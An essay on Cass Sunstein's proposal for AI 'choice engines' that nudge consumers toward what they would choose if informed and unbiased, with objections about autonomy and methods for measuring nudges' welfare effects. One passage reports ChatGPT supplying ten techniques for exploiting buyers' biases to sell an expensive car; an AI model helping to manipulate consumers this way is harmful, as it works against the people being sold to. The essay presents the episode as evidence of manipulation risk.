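# Judging AI recommendations by welfare and idealized choice, and whether the choice is the person's own

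## Nudges, AI recommendations and the question of what makes them good

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people toward one of them without removing the others or much changing what they cost. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*, and governments, employers and companies have since used the idea widely. In 2024 Sunstein began to argue that artificial intelligence could do something similar for each individual, using facts about a person's circumstances and tastes to recommend a car, a refrigerator or a retirement plan. A common standard for judging such steering is that it should move people toward what they would choose if they were well informed and free of predictable errors, and should leave them free to choose something else. Critics answer that steering can pass both tests even when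 the person's own judgment plays no part in the result.

### The pension default

Automatic enrolment in a workplace pension is the standard example of a nudge. Previously, a new employee had to fill in a form to save for retirement. Under automatic enrolment, her employer signs her up, and she fills in a form only if she wants to leave or pick a different plan. Her options and pay are the same either way, yet more people save when saving is the default.

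Defaults are part of what Thaler and Sunstein call choice architecture, the design of the setting in which people choose, including the order of a menu, the wording of a question and the number of clicks a shopper needs to exit. Some design is unavoidable, since an employer needs a rule for employees who never return an enrolment form. Sunstein (2026), in *Nudging and Its Discontents*, divides nudges into educative ones, such as labels, warnings and reminders, and architectural ones, such as automatic enrolment. Unlike a label, which mostly gives people something to consider, a default works just as well on people who don't think about it at all.

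The case for the default rests on the claim that people often choose against their own aims. A systematic tendency to do so is a behavioral bias. The bias that matters most for pensions is present bias, which means neglecting one's own future more than any reasonable discounting of later money would justify. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, gives the example of a fuel-efficient car that costs $800 more than its rival and saves $8,000 over ten years. A buyer who rejects it only because she would have to pay the $800 today imposes a cost on her later self. Economists call that cost an internality, by analogy with an externality, which falls on other people.

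It is not yet clear how common such mistakes are. Sunstein cites Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, who studied what happened after misstated fuel-economy figures were corrected. They found that car buyers acted as if they would pay only 16 to 39 cents more up front to save a dollar of future fuel costs, even after those costs were discounted at 4 percent. But Sunstein also cites research in which buyers changed their choice of car as gas prices changed, which suggests that they were paying attention to fuel costs. Buyers may also turn down the efficient car simply because they prefer the other one.

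Thaler and Sunstein named their position libertarian paternalism. It is paternalistic because it tries to make people better off than their unaided choices would, and libertarian because they can still go their own way. How much freedom people keep can vary. Software that helps employees pick a retirement plan might just list suitable plans. It might add "are you sure?" queries and extra clicks before the expensive ones, which Sunstein counts as moderately paternalistic, or forbid every plan except the one it rates best. Sunstein favors wide freedom of choice but treats welfare as more basic, calling freedom of choice "only a presumption" that could give way where present bias is rampant and internalities are large.

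### Three views of welfare

Higher savings may not make the employee's life better, because the money that goes into the pension comes out of something else, perhaps restaurant meals or a child's college fund. To tell whether she is better off, we need a view of welfare, which is how well a person's life goes for her. Philosophers commonly sort such views into three families, a division Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

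Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering, so the pension is good for the employee if it makes her working years and old age, taken together, more enjoyable. Preference theorists hold that her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants or, in many versions, what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Some of their lists include autonomy.

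Sunstein himself uses several kinds of evidence. In *Brave New World?* he argues against calorie labels partly on the ground that they may leave some people sad and ashamed, which is a hedonist's reason. He also counts against graphic warnings on sugary drinks the finding that the average person in a large sample would pay about a dollar not to see them, which is evidence about preferences. In the 2026 essay on nudging's critics, his example of a nudge that really helps people is one that lengthens their lives. A longer life would appear on most objective lists, though hedonist and preference theories can usually explain its value as well.

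The three views will agree about many ordinary recommendations of pensions and cars. They can disagree about a person who spends her money now and understands the consequences, or about a person who is perfectly content with a result she had no part in choosing.

### From nudges to choice engines

Sunstein defines a choice engine as a tool, typically online, that makes one or more recommendations after people give it some information about themselves and their preferences. A simple algorithm can handle a shopper's request for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and has at least eight hours of battery life. A language model can take vaguer requests. In 2024, Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and asked what breed to get. He thought the list of eight breeds it gave him was excellent.

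The laptop search only filters options, but an engine becomes paternalistic when it also corrects for what the buyer overlooks. A car buyer might describe what she likes, and the engine would add the running costs she tends to neglect. It would then rank the cars Good, Better and Best, or mark one "Best For You" and show the rest on request. The recommended car could be one she would never have seriously considered. Even the amount of detail on the screen could depend on a guess about what she would pick if she were informed and unbiased, which is the standard used throughout the proposal.

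Sunstein's reason for not simply adding more nudges of the old kind is that people differ, and a nudge aimed at everyone can affect the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on the people who need help. Some households would pay to receive a report on their energy use, while others would pay not to receive one. Automatic enrolment might do nothing for workers who would have joined anyway, while workers whom the plan does not suit stay in it out of inertia. An engine that knew enough about each person could steer only those who would benefit.

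Sunstein developed the proposal over about two years. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he suggested that engines could save consumers money and time and improve their health and safety. In *AI, Reducing Internalities and Externalities* (2024), he also considered costs to other people, and suggested that engines might nudge consumers to take account of those costs, or even require them to. *Brave new world?* (2025), a longer paper he drafted in July 2024, dealt with engines that the law authorizes or requires. In its abstract, he claimed that they can "preserve autonomy" while correcting biases. Autonomy here means freedom of choice, since the paper's argument is about keeping the other options open. He then included the proposal in his book *Manipulation*, in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

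*Liberal AI* (17 February 2026) moves the discussion from consumer welfare to political philosophy. Sunstein now presents choice engines as a way to serve liberal goals, and adds respect for dignity to what they can achieve. He draws on John Stuart Mill, author of *On Liberty*, and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who both defended freedom partly on the ground that outsiders know too little to choose well for others. The 2024 draft closed with the hope that choice engines could make life less nasty, brutish, short and hard, and the 2026 abstract repeats that hope, adding "and more free".

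Sunstein has pointed out risks from the start. An engine may be coarse, using little more than age and income. It may be biased, since language models show some human biases and might develop others that nobody has yet identified. Its designers may serve their own interests, for example by building a pension engine to enrol workers in high-fee plans that benefit the provider. In a small demonstration of the risk of manipulation, Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a guide to exploiting behavioral biases so that consumers would buy an expensive car. It gave ten techniques, including showing even more expensive cars first to make the target car's price look reasonable, and adding a slightly more expensive, less attractive model as a decoy. The guide opened and closed with remarks on ethics, which Sunstein observes a seller could easily ignore.

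He mostly proposes consumer protection measures. He would scrutinize engines for deception and manipulation, and he suggests legal limits on hidden fees and on "dominated" options, which are worse than another available option in every way that matters. All of these dangers are ways an engine can serve its user badly. Suppose regulators dealt with them all.

### The objection, and two questions inside it

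Brendan McCord founded the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships and seminars for people who build AI. In the institute's 2026 essay *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, he argues that even a recommendation engine that works well can reduce a person's autonomy. He imagines a woman who accepts a well-designed engine's advice and gets a better car than she would have found alone. She could have refused, so under Sunstein's framework her welfare has increased and she has lost no freedom. But if the engine weighed the tradeoffs and also supplied the standard for "best", McCord thinks she has gained agency, the capacity to get what she wants, and lost autonomy, which he defines as authorship of the criteria by which she assesses her options. He argues that the framework gives no way to distinguish her from someone who does equally well by her own good judgment, and that years of such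 help would wear down her ability to judge.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) draws a similar distinction, describing a dilemma that predates McCord's essay. People who refuse AI help risk becoming ineffective in a complicated world, but if they accept it, they risk losing their autonomy as automated systems come to shape their priorities.

Whether a person is free to refuse and whether her own judgment decides are separate questions, though they are easily confused. In the pension example, an employee who reads the plan documents, compares the fees and stays in the default fund is free to leave, and her own judgment decides. A colleague who never reads the documents is just as free to leave and owns the same fund, but the employer's judgment decides for him. A person can also use his own judgment to give up the freedom to back out later. For example, a man who expects to spend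 his savings early might lock them in an account that pays out nothing before he turns sixty.

An outsider can check whether a person is free to refuse by looking at her options and how burdensome it is to decline. To tell whether her own judgment decided, the outsider has to know how she arrived at the choice. Showing that she could refuse therefore doesn't resolve a worry about her judgment, though it has sometimes been treated as if it did. When critics charged that nudges threaten human agency, Sunstein (2015) replied in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that agency is "fully retained" because nudges do not compromise freedom of choice. In that sense, the man with the unopened envelope fully retains his agency.

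The two questions still bear on each other. The law professor Thomas A. Smith, in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), considers advice that is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgment. He grants that deferring to it is often rational, but he worries about doing so repeatedly over a career, especially in institutions that demand a justification only from those who depart from the recommendation. An official in such an institution can still formally refuse, but she must write a memo each time she does, and eventually she may be too out of practice to justify a refusal well.

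In *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, Sunstein points out that people often do not wish to choose, and that making them do so overrides their wishes and can badly compromise their autonomy. The employee who left the envelope unopened may have had better things to do and been content to leave pensions to his employer. He would then have delegated the choice, provided he decided to leave the envelope shut and did not merely forget it.

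Sunstein appears not to have answered McCord by name. McCord describes *Liberal AI* as a paper for a lecture at Oxford, which OxTalks' *Institute for Ethics in AI 5th Annual Lecture* (2026) listed for 22 May at Jesus College. The advance abstract described a talk on how AI can overcome the human errors that produce discrimination and unfairness, and why it cannot overcome randomness and contingency. It did not mention choice engines, and no report of what Sunstein said seems to have appeared. His November essay on nudging responds to a different complaint from McCord's, that nudges are too weak or distract from stronger measures.

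Sunstein's *Mill, Hayek, and Liberalism* (August 2026) comes closest to a reply. It separates several arguments that Mill ran together, including that people know their own circumstances better than any outsider does, and that people develop their faculties only by using them. Sunstein writes that the second "is not an argument that choosers know better than outsiders," and he allows that self-development and individuality may be Mill's central concerns. A sufficiently knowledgeable engine would weaken the argument from what choosers know, but not the argument from self-development. This is very close to McCord's reading of Mill, though Sunstein draws the distinction as a point about the history of liberalism and does not apply it to choice engines.

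## How the informed, unbiased chooser serves as a standard

Sunstein judges a recommendation by what the person would choose if she were well informed and unbiased. This hypothetical version of her is the idealized chooser. A human or software adviser sees only what the actual person does and has to infer what the idealized chooser would pick.

### A car purchase, step by step

Suppose a buyer chooses a gasoline car over a hybrid that costs $4,000 more but is otherwise the same. Over the years she would own it, the hybrid would have saved her $8,000 in fuel, after a reasonable discount for later savings.

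On the traditional view in economics, she must prefer the gasoline car because she chose it. An adviser who uses the idealized chooser also asks what she didn't know. Perhaps she never saw a fuel estimate, or couldn't turn miles per gallon into dollars. If she read the label and understood it, the adviser then looks for a bias, and the obvious candidate is present bias. *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* (Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem, 2021) estimates that car buyers count a dollar of fuel as only 16 to 39 cents. If she does the same, the $8,000 looks to her like $1,280 to $3,120, which is too little to justify paying $4,000.

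To infer what she would have chosen without the bias, the adviser counts each dollar of fuel as a full dollar and leaves her other preferences unchanged. The hybrid then comes out $4,000 ahead, so the adviser concludes that she gave up $4,000 by choosing the gasoline car. A choice engine advising the next such buyer could label the hybrid "Best For You" and show the fuel savings beside the price, while still listing the gasoline car.

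| Weight given to a dollar of discounted fuel costs | How large the $8,000 saving looks | Saving minus the extra $4,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 cents | $1,280 | −$2,720 | Gasoline car |
| 39 cents | $3,120 | −$880 | Gasoline car |
| 50 cents | $4,000 | $0 | Indifferent |
| $1 | $8,000 | +$4,000 | Hybrid |

The engine would not have to eliminate her present bias, because she will choose the hybrid if she counts each dollar of future savings as more than 50 cents. That threshold depends on the prices. The efficient car in Sunstein's example costs only $800 extra. If its $8,000 in savings arrives evenly over the ten years, it is worth about $6,500 today at a discount rate of 4 percent. Even a buyer who counts only 16 cents on the dollar would value those savings at more than $1,000, so she should still buy the efficient car. Someone who turns it down is either much more short-sighted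 than the buyers in the study or has some other reason.

The inference is difficult because the buyer may have other reasons for her choice. Suppose instead that the gasoline car has a stronger engine, for which she would pay $5,000. Correcting her view of fuel costs would then not change her choice, and an adviser who talked her into the hybrid would leave her $1,000 worse off. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) discusses Susan, who picks a Toyota RAV4 over the hybrid version because of present bias. He judges that she made a mistake, but only if nothing else explains her choice, such as a shortage of cash on the day. Looks, handling, reliability, storage space and trips to the gas station can also affect such a decision, and the adviser has to judge those correctly too.

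### What the fuel-economy evidence measures

About 1.6 million vehicles, including the Hyundai Elantra and the Kia Rio, had fuel-economy ratings that were too high until the automakers corrected them. NBER's *Car Buyers Seem to Undervalue Fuel Economy* reports that Gillingham and colleagues used records of new-car sales across the United States from August 2011 to June 2014 and estimated that the affected models lost 1.2 percent of their price, or just under $300. The cars themselves had not changed, so the researchers could attribute the drop to buyers' response to the higher fuel costs. If buyers had counted those costs in full, the amount they were willing to pay would have fallen roughly two and a half to six times as much.

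This result is an average across a market, and some buyers may have weighed fuel costs carefully while others ignored them. A recommendation engine that assumed every customer had the average bias would "correct" people who had made no error. The price change also doesn't show why buyers responded so little. They may have neglected future costs, or failed to notice the new ratings despite wide news coverage.

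Researchers can sometimes distinguish the effects of missing information from those of bias by supplying the information. In *Brave new world?*, Sunstein cites work by Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel, who took aggressive steps to inform consumers about fuel economy and found that they did not choose different vehicles. The consumers may have already known enough and wanted other things from a car, or the facts alone may not have been enough to overcome present bias. Sunstein also cites Denvil Duncan and colleagues, who found that many people bought a standard car when a hybrid would have saved them money. The researchers had trouble identifying any feature of the standard car that would justify the choice. That looks more like a mistake, although this conclusion depends on the researchers having considered every feature that matters. Sunstein suspects that present bias or limited attention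 plays some role in car buying, but he warns that "a hunch is not evidence."

### The working presumption

Sunstein's working presumption, which underlies the car example, is that outsiders should treat each person as the best judge of what will promote her own well-being, to the extent that she is adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioral biases. It covers choices that mainly affect the chooser. Under it, an adviser should defer to the car buyer about engine power and styling, but not about fuel savings that she overlooked. Sunstein applies the same two conditions to choice engines in *Liberal AI*, and McCord says in the Cosmos Institute essay that the paper's whole argument depends on them.

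Nobody can observe the idealized version of a particular buyer, so Sunstein proposes looking for actual choices made under good conditions. He asks what people choose when they are informed, when they make an active decision instead of staying with a default, when they are free of present bias or unrealistic optimism, and when they pay attention to every important feature of the options. In *Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2021) adds the choices of consistent people, who are not swayed by plainly irrelevant factors. For example, if employees join a pension plan when they have to opt in and also stay when they have to opt out, the wording of the form probably did not determine their choice.

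The evidence can also come from the same person at another time. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, imagine a man named Norman who orders lunch a week ahead. He might choose a salad if he orders at one o'clock, just after eating, and a sandwich if he orders at four, when he is hungry. If hunger distorts his judgment, his one o'clock order shows what he would choose without the distortion. The adviser still needs some reason to think that hunger, rather than a full stomach, distorts Norman's judgment.

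Sunstein's presumption allows exceptions even when both conditions hold. People's chosen ends might lead them to die early or become seriously ill without giving them nearly enough in return, on any plausible account of welfare. An outsider could then have grounds to override their choices. Sunstein would use this exception rarely, because he thinks reasonable people can live well in a great many ways.

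An adviser also has to decide how strongly to steer people. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, argues that nudges often do better than mandates when people differ, but that the case for mandates is stronger when all or most people err. Where people differ and are also informed and unbiased, he thinks it makes sense to leave them alone. The option to refuse is therefore partly a safeguard against the adviser's own errors. The buyer who wants the stronger engine can ignore the "Best For You" label, even if the program lacked information about that preference.

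### What Mill and Hayek thought outsiders could not know

The presumption in favor of the chooser draws on an older argument about knowledge. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that society may use power against a person only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. He argued partly that ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else" about their own feelings and circumstances. Officials have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong in general or just wrong for a particular person. Hayek likewise based the argument for liberty on our "irremediable ignorance" of most of what other people know. He thought prices let people use knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, which no planning office could gather.

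Mill compared what choosers know with what outsiders know, and behavioral research indicates that choosers know less than he thought. Sunstein argued against Mill in The New York Review of Books that outsiders may know the probabilities much better than choosers do, for instance when optimism leads people to skip sensible precautions. But a regulator who wrote one rule for the whole country still had to rely on general presumptions, so Mill's point about outsiders stood.

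A well-informed choice engine could undermine that half too. It might have a record of how far the buyer drives each year, which she remembers only vaguely, and could draw on the experience of thousands of similar owners.

How far Mill's argument holds depends on what information the engine needs. Fuel consumption is a fact about the car, and a program can easily have better information about it than the buyer does. How much she enjoys driving is harder to find out, since nobody else has direct access to her experience. But Sunstein points out that a chooser needs to know how she *will* feel, and she can be wrong about that. In one of his examples, Sarah Masters turns down a $75 package that includes a rear-view camera. She knows how she feels about driving without one, but people who have used the camera may be a better guide to whether she would come to value it.

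In the Cosmos Institute essay, McCord doubts that an engine could collect the knowledge Hayek had in mind, because much of it forms only as people deal with uncertainty and live with the results. A buyer may not know how much she cares about a quiet cabin until she has test-driven a noisy car. This is a good objection to an engine that picks a car for someone who never looks at any. It is weaker against an engine that sends her a shortlist and suggests test drives, since she can still learn from the drives.

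Mill also had reasons for leaving people free that do not depend on what they know, including that people develop their judgment by using it. The economist Douglas Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), gives another reason, that a person's views about her life are paramount because it is her life. Sunstein takes this to be a point about respect and autonomy, not welfare. He quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who asks what becomes of people's self-respect when others manipulate their choices toward what the manipulators see, "perhaps rightly", as those people's best interest. Waldron's question would still apply if the recommendation engine were perfectly informed.

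Mill accepted a limited version of the informed chooser. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought a bystander could pull him back without infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only dangerous, Mill thought the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Mill would act on what the man would choose if he knew about the bridge, but would leave him to decide how much risk to take.

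### Apples, pears and the means to an end

Bernheim makes a distinction central to his approach that is similar to the one between knowing about the bridge and deciding how much risk to accept. Direct judgments concern outcomes that a person cares about for their own sake, and indirect judgments concern the options that lead to those outcomes. He thinks behavioral economics has shown that people make poor indirect judgments, but not that they make poor direct ones.

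Bernheim's example is a woman named Norma who must choose between two closed boxes. The red box contains apples and the yellow box contains pears. Norma once looked inside both, but she now misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas. She likes bananas better than apples and apples better than pears, so she picks the yellow box and ends up with the fruit she likes least. If she had looked again, she would have picked the red one. Her ranking of the fruits is a direct judgment, and Bernheim sees nothing wrong with it. Her choice of box is an indirect judgment, which failed because she was wrong about what the yellow box contained.

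Bernheim and Taubinsky express the same idea in symbols. A person chooses an action *x* from the set *X* of actions open to her. The function *g* gives the outcome of each action, and *u* measures how much she values each outcome. She tries to solve

max *u*(*g*(*x*)), for *x* in *X*.

Someone could object to Norma's choice on the grounds that she misunderstands which actions are available (*X*), misunderstands what they lead to (*g*), fails to pick the action that scores highest, or values the wrong things (*u*). Her error is in *g*. Bernheim and Taubinsky accept misunderstandings of *X* and *g* as grounds for calling a choice a mistake, but they reject complaints about *u*. They are wary of claims that someone failed to pick the highest-scoring action, because an outsider usually has to assume he knows *u* to detect the failure.

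They want to avoid circular reasoning, in which economists identify biased choices by comparing them with people's true preferences, but infer those preferences from unbiased choices. Their test for a mistake has two conditions. First, the person would choose one of the rejected options in some other setting, with a different menu or presentation. Second, her original choice rests on a misunderstanding of the options that conflicts with information she had, and the other choice does not. Norma meets both conditions, since she would take the red box if the boxes were open, and she chose the yellow one because she forgot what she had seen.

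The car buyer is a harder case. If she thinks the hybrid would save her $2,000 when the label shows $8,000, she has *g* wrong, and her refusal can count as a mistake under the test. But perhaps she understands the figure and cares much less about money that arrives later. Sunstein would call that present bias, try to correct it, and count the $4,000 she gave up as a loss. Bernheim and Taubinsky allow that what looks like weakness of will may be an objective the person really holds at the moment of choice. In that case the critic is objecting to *u*, and the $4,000 may not be a loss.

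Sunstein makes a related distinction between means paternalism and ends paternalism. Means paternalism helps people reach goals they already have, as a GPS device directs a driver to an address she typed in. He describes Pamela Harston, who is eligible for a tax credit and keeps meaning to apply for it next month. A reminder would help her do what she already intends to do. Automatic enrolment in a pension is also means paternalism if most employees want to be in the plan and fail to join out of inertia. Ends paternalism would replace the goal itself, for example by sending the driver to a gym when she asked for a restaurant.

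How much force an intervention uses is separate from whether it targets people's means or their ends. Sunstein allows that a ban on trans fats could count as means paternalism, since it may serve the health that people want for themselves. An engine might recommend the safest car to a buyer who knows the risks and prefers a fast one. Although she can refuse with one click, the engine is promoting an end that isn't hers.

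Whether something counts as a means or an end also depends on how an adviser describes the end, as Sunstein argues against Bernheim. Norma presumably wants an apple as a means to something else, such as good taste, health or a pleasant afternoon, and ultimately to a good life. If a good life is her only end, then everything she chooses is a means to it, and a promise to respect her ends commits an adviser to almost nothing. But if her ends include particular things, such as pizza instead of salad or an exciting life instead of a long one, the promise rules out a good deal of interference.

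Bernheim anticipates part of this, granting that people may want fruit for the sake of certain mental states and that choosing fruit would then be an indirect judgment as well. But he argues that if Norma has eaten enough apples, pears and bananas to know what each is like, her choice among open boxes will accurately reflect what she ultimately wants. Sunstein answers that for many choices people lack that familiarity, and that present bias can mislead even those who have it. Cars illustrate his point better than fruit does, because most people buy one only every few years and nobody has lived for a decade with the car she is about to choose. But drivers pay for fuel every week, so they may be quite good judges of fuel costs.

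### The informed self as a theory of welfare

Philosophers originally developed the idea of the informed chooser to define what it means for something to be good for a person. In an early version, from Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), a person's good on the whole is what she would now want if she accurately foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of every course open to her. Adequate imagination requires more than information, since a car buyer can read that she will save $8,000 without picturing the years of paying for fuel. Sidgwick did not base his own theory on this account, and he ended up a hedonist.

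In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt turned imagining an informed chooser into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the right moments, without anyone telling her what to value. Brandt calls the desires that survive this process rational. Someone who has avoided dogs ever since one bit him as a child might lose the aversion after thinking often enough about how gentle most dogs are. If he still disliked dogs afterward, Brandt would count the dislike as rational.

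Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), changed the question from what the informed person would want for herself to what she would want for the person she actually is. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk would make him feel worse and clear fluids would help. A fully informed version of him, whom Railton calls Lonnie-Plus, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The change matters because the informed and actual selves have different needs. A fully informed car buyer would not need a fuel-economy guide, but she would want her uninformed self to read one. These are often called ideal-advisor theories, since the informed self advises the actual one.

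Under the ideal advisor theory, a person can be wrong about her own good, but no one else's opinion determines what it is. Lonnie himself, if better informed, would judge his craving a poor guide. The theory also explains why two people can need different advice, because their informed selves may want different things for them. Critics dispute whether anyone could absorb all the information this requires and remain a suitable advisor.

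For Railton, facts about what Lonnie's informed self would want determine what is good for Lonnie. Sunstein makes the weaker claim that outsiders *should treat* informed and unbiased people as the best judges of their own welfare, and he deliberately avoids saying that they are. He hopes that hedonists, preference theorists and objective-list theorists can all accept this as a practical rule while still disagreeing about what welfare is.

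The two positions disagree about people whose considered choices seem terrible for them. Sunstein suspects that someone who chooses a painful, brutal and short life is almost always missing information or suffering from a bias, perhaps one that nobody has named. But he admits that a person might simply prefer such a life, and he thinks something would have gone wrong even then. A strict ideal-advisor theorist would have to say that this life was best for Lonnie if Lonnie-Plus knew everything relevant and still wanted it for him.

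## How the welfare effect of a nudge or recommendation is measured

Researchers usually judge a nudge by how much it changes behavior. If a letter gets households to use less gas and costs little to send, it counts as a success. But the households may have put up with cold rooms or resented the letter, and data on gas use wouldn't show either. To find out whether people are better off, researchers have to estimate how much the idealized chooser would value the change, usually in dollars. The three main kinds of evidence are what people would pay to get or avoid the nudge, what they choose after learning the facts, and how they say they feel.

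### What people would pay

Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, measured in dollars how much households valued home energy reports, which are one-page letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbors' and offer tips for using less. The study covered 19,929 households in upstate New York, and a random half of them received up to four reports in the winter of 2014–15. The last report came with a survey that offered different combinations of money and further reports. If a household preferred four more reports and a $9 check over a $10 check alone, it valued the reports at $1 or more. Households could also give up money to make the letters stop. Their answers determined the size of the check and whether the letters continued.

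J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States* found that households would pay an average of about $2.80 for another year of reports. One in five would pay at least $9, while 34 percent did not want the reports even for free. Reminding people that the reports compared them with their neighbors lowered the average amount they would pay by 69 cents. Heavy energy users were especially likely to say that the reports made them feel pressured or guilty.

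A price like this can reflect everything a household notices about the reports, including lower bills, the cost of insulation, time spent turning off lights, a chillier house, and pride or guilt. It could also include how much people like or dislike making their own decisions. It leaves out the cost of sending the letters and the harm that emissions do to other people, so the researchers added those separately. They estimated a total gain of 77 cents per household. If they had ignored the roughly $2.10 in costs that each household bore outside its energy bill, they would have found a gain of about $2.87, almost four times as large.

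The method assumes that people know what the nudge is worth to them. In a draft of the paper, Allcott and Kessler (2016) explained that they trusted the households' answers because the households had already received the reports for a year. That experience brings the households closer to the idealized chooser. A car buyer who had never used an AI adviser would have much less basis for saying what one was worth to her.

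The economist Linda Thunström used the same approach for calorie labels, but with an imaginary restaurant meal. In *Welfare effects of nudges* (2019), she asked 417 Americans to choose between shrimp pasta and meatballs with pasta. They knew that one meal had 500 calories and the other 1,000, but not which was which. The survey always assigned 1,000 calories to the meal the person preferred. On average, people said they would pay 39 cents for the calorie information. About 40 percent valued it at 30 cents or more, about 22 percent would pay at least 30 cents to avoid it, and most of the others hardly cared.

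Thunström then looked at whether the label affected the people it was meant to help. Among people with high self-control, those who did not see the calories would pay an extra $6.70 for their favorite meal, and those who saw them would pay $4.43. Among people with low self-control, the figures were $5.15 without the label and $5.34 with it, so there was no sign that it discouraged them from choosing the heavier meal. People with low self-control also tended to feel worse about the label and to value it less, though both correlations were weak.

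When someone with poor self-control is willing to pay little for a calorie label, the reason is hard to determine. The label may only make her meal less enjoyable, or, as Thunström acknowledges, the poor self-control that leads her to overeat may also lead her to undervalue a label that could help. Willingness to pay is itself a choice, so researchers can rely on it only if the person is informed and unbiased about the nudge.

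### What people choose once they know the facts

Researchers can inform people and treat what they then choose as the benchmark, instead of asking them to price a nudge. In *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science* (2017), the economist Michael Woodford describes an example by Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky. A representative sample of American consumers chose between incandescent and more efficient compact fluorescent light bulbs at various prices, with and without information about energy costs. The information made them substantially more willing to buy the fluorescent bulbs. Allcott and Taubinsky took the informed choices as people's true preferences and the difference from the uninformed choices as the effect of inattention. They calculated that a modest subsidy for fluorescent bulbs would raise welfare, while a ban on incandescent bulbs would lower it because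 some informed people still wanted them.

This benchmark corrects for missing information and inattention, but not for every bias. A shopper who reads the energy costs and still buys the cheap bulb out of present bias counts as having chosen well. The method also assumes that the information affects choices only by informing people. If it also made them feel that the experimenter expected them to buy the efficient bulb, their choices would overstate how much they wanted it.

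For some purchases, researchers can calculate what an informed person should be willing to pay. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, asked drivers what they would pay to lease several sedans if gas were free, then subtracted what each driver would spend on gas. Suppose a driver likes a 23-mpg car and a 30-mpg car equally when gas is free, but the 23-mpg car would cost her $300 more a year in gas. She should want a discount of at least $300 to choose the 23-mpg car. If she would choose it for a discount of $170, she is overvaluing it by $130.

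Those figures are close to the averages for the 1,267 people in the final sample, who overvalued the less efficient car by $135 a year. They counted about 56 cents of each dollar of extra gas, compared with 16 to 39 cents in the study of corrected fuel-economy ratings. No one leased a car, although participants earned more when their choices matched the values they had given earlier. The benchmark also depends on whether people can say accurately what a car would be worth to them if gas were free.

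There is no similar calculation for soda. In a second experiment, with 2,619 people, the researchers estimated bias from a nutrition quiz and from whether participants thought they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. They defined an unbiased consumer as someone who scores as well on the quiz as dietitians and nutritionists and does not think she drinks sugary drinks too often. By that standard, participants overvalued a 12-pack by an average of $2.56. The researchers acknowledge that this estimate rests on strong assumptions.

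Another option is to infer people's preferences from a theory of how they make mistakes. Woodford discusses a theory by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, in which people undervalue future rewards because they picture them less clearly than immediate ones. This complicates using choices made well in advance as the unbiased benchmark. If the theory is right, an employee who promises to save more in five years is judging consequences she can barely picture, so her promise may be no better a guide to what she wants than her decision about this month's pay.

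In *AI Financial Advice*, the economists Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used life-cycle theory as a benchmark for language models' recommendations. Under this theory, people should save while they work and draw on the savings in retirement, so that their spending stays fairly steady. The economists collected questions from 1,000 people, put them to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated lives from age 22 to 90. The advice would move people closer to the theory, with larger savings buffers and more money in diversified stock funds. But MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that questions from people with low financial literacy led to nearly $50,000 less wealth at age 60 than questions from people with high literacy, even with the same income and investment returns.

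More wealth does not always mean more welfare. Women's questions led to nearly $60,000 less wealth than men's, largely because the models recommended fewer stocks. If the women wanted less risk, a smaller but safer fund might suit them better. However, about a third of the gap arose because the models recommended fewer stocks when an otherwise identical question came from a woman. The researchers say this could reflect a reasonable guess about preferences or a bias learned from training data. The simulation measures only dollars, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

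### Why a better average can mean lower welfare

A nudge can reduce the average mistake and still make people worse off. Allcott and colleagues illustrate this with a soda market that has two kinds of shoppers. Inattentive shoppers ignore both their health and warning labels. "Health nuts" already choose well but overreact to the label.

Suppose half the shoppers are inattentive and overvalue a 12-pack by $2, while the other half value it correctly. A warning label has no effect on the first group but makes the second group undervalue the pack by $1.

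| Shoppers | Error without label | Error with label | Error squared, without label | Error squared, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | +$2 | +$2 | 4 | 4 |
| Health-conscious | $0 | −$1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | +$1 | +$0.50 | 2 | 2.5 |

With the label, nobody chooses better than before, and some health-conscious shoppers turn down soda they would have been glad to buy. The label still appears to work because soda sales fall and the average error drops by half.

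The table includes squared errors because the harm from an error grows roughly with its square. A shopper who overvalues soda by $2 buys by mistake only when the pack is worth up to $2 less to her than its price. If her error were $4, that range would be twice as wide, and the average mistake would cost her twice as much.

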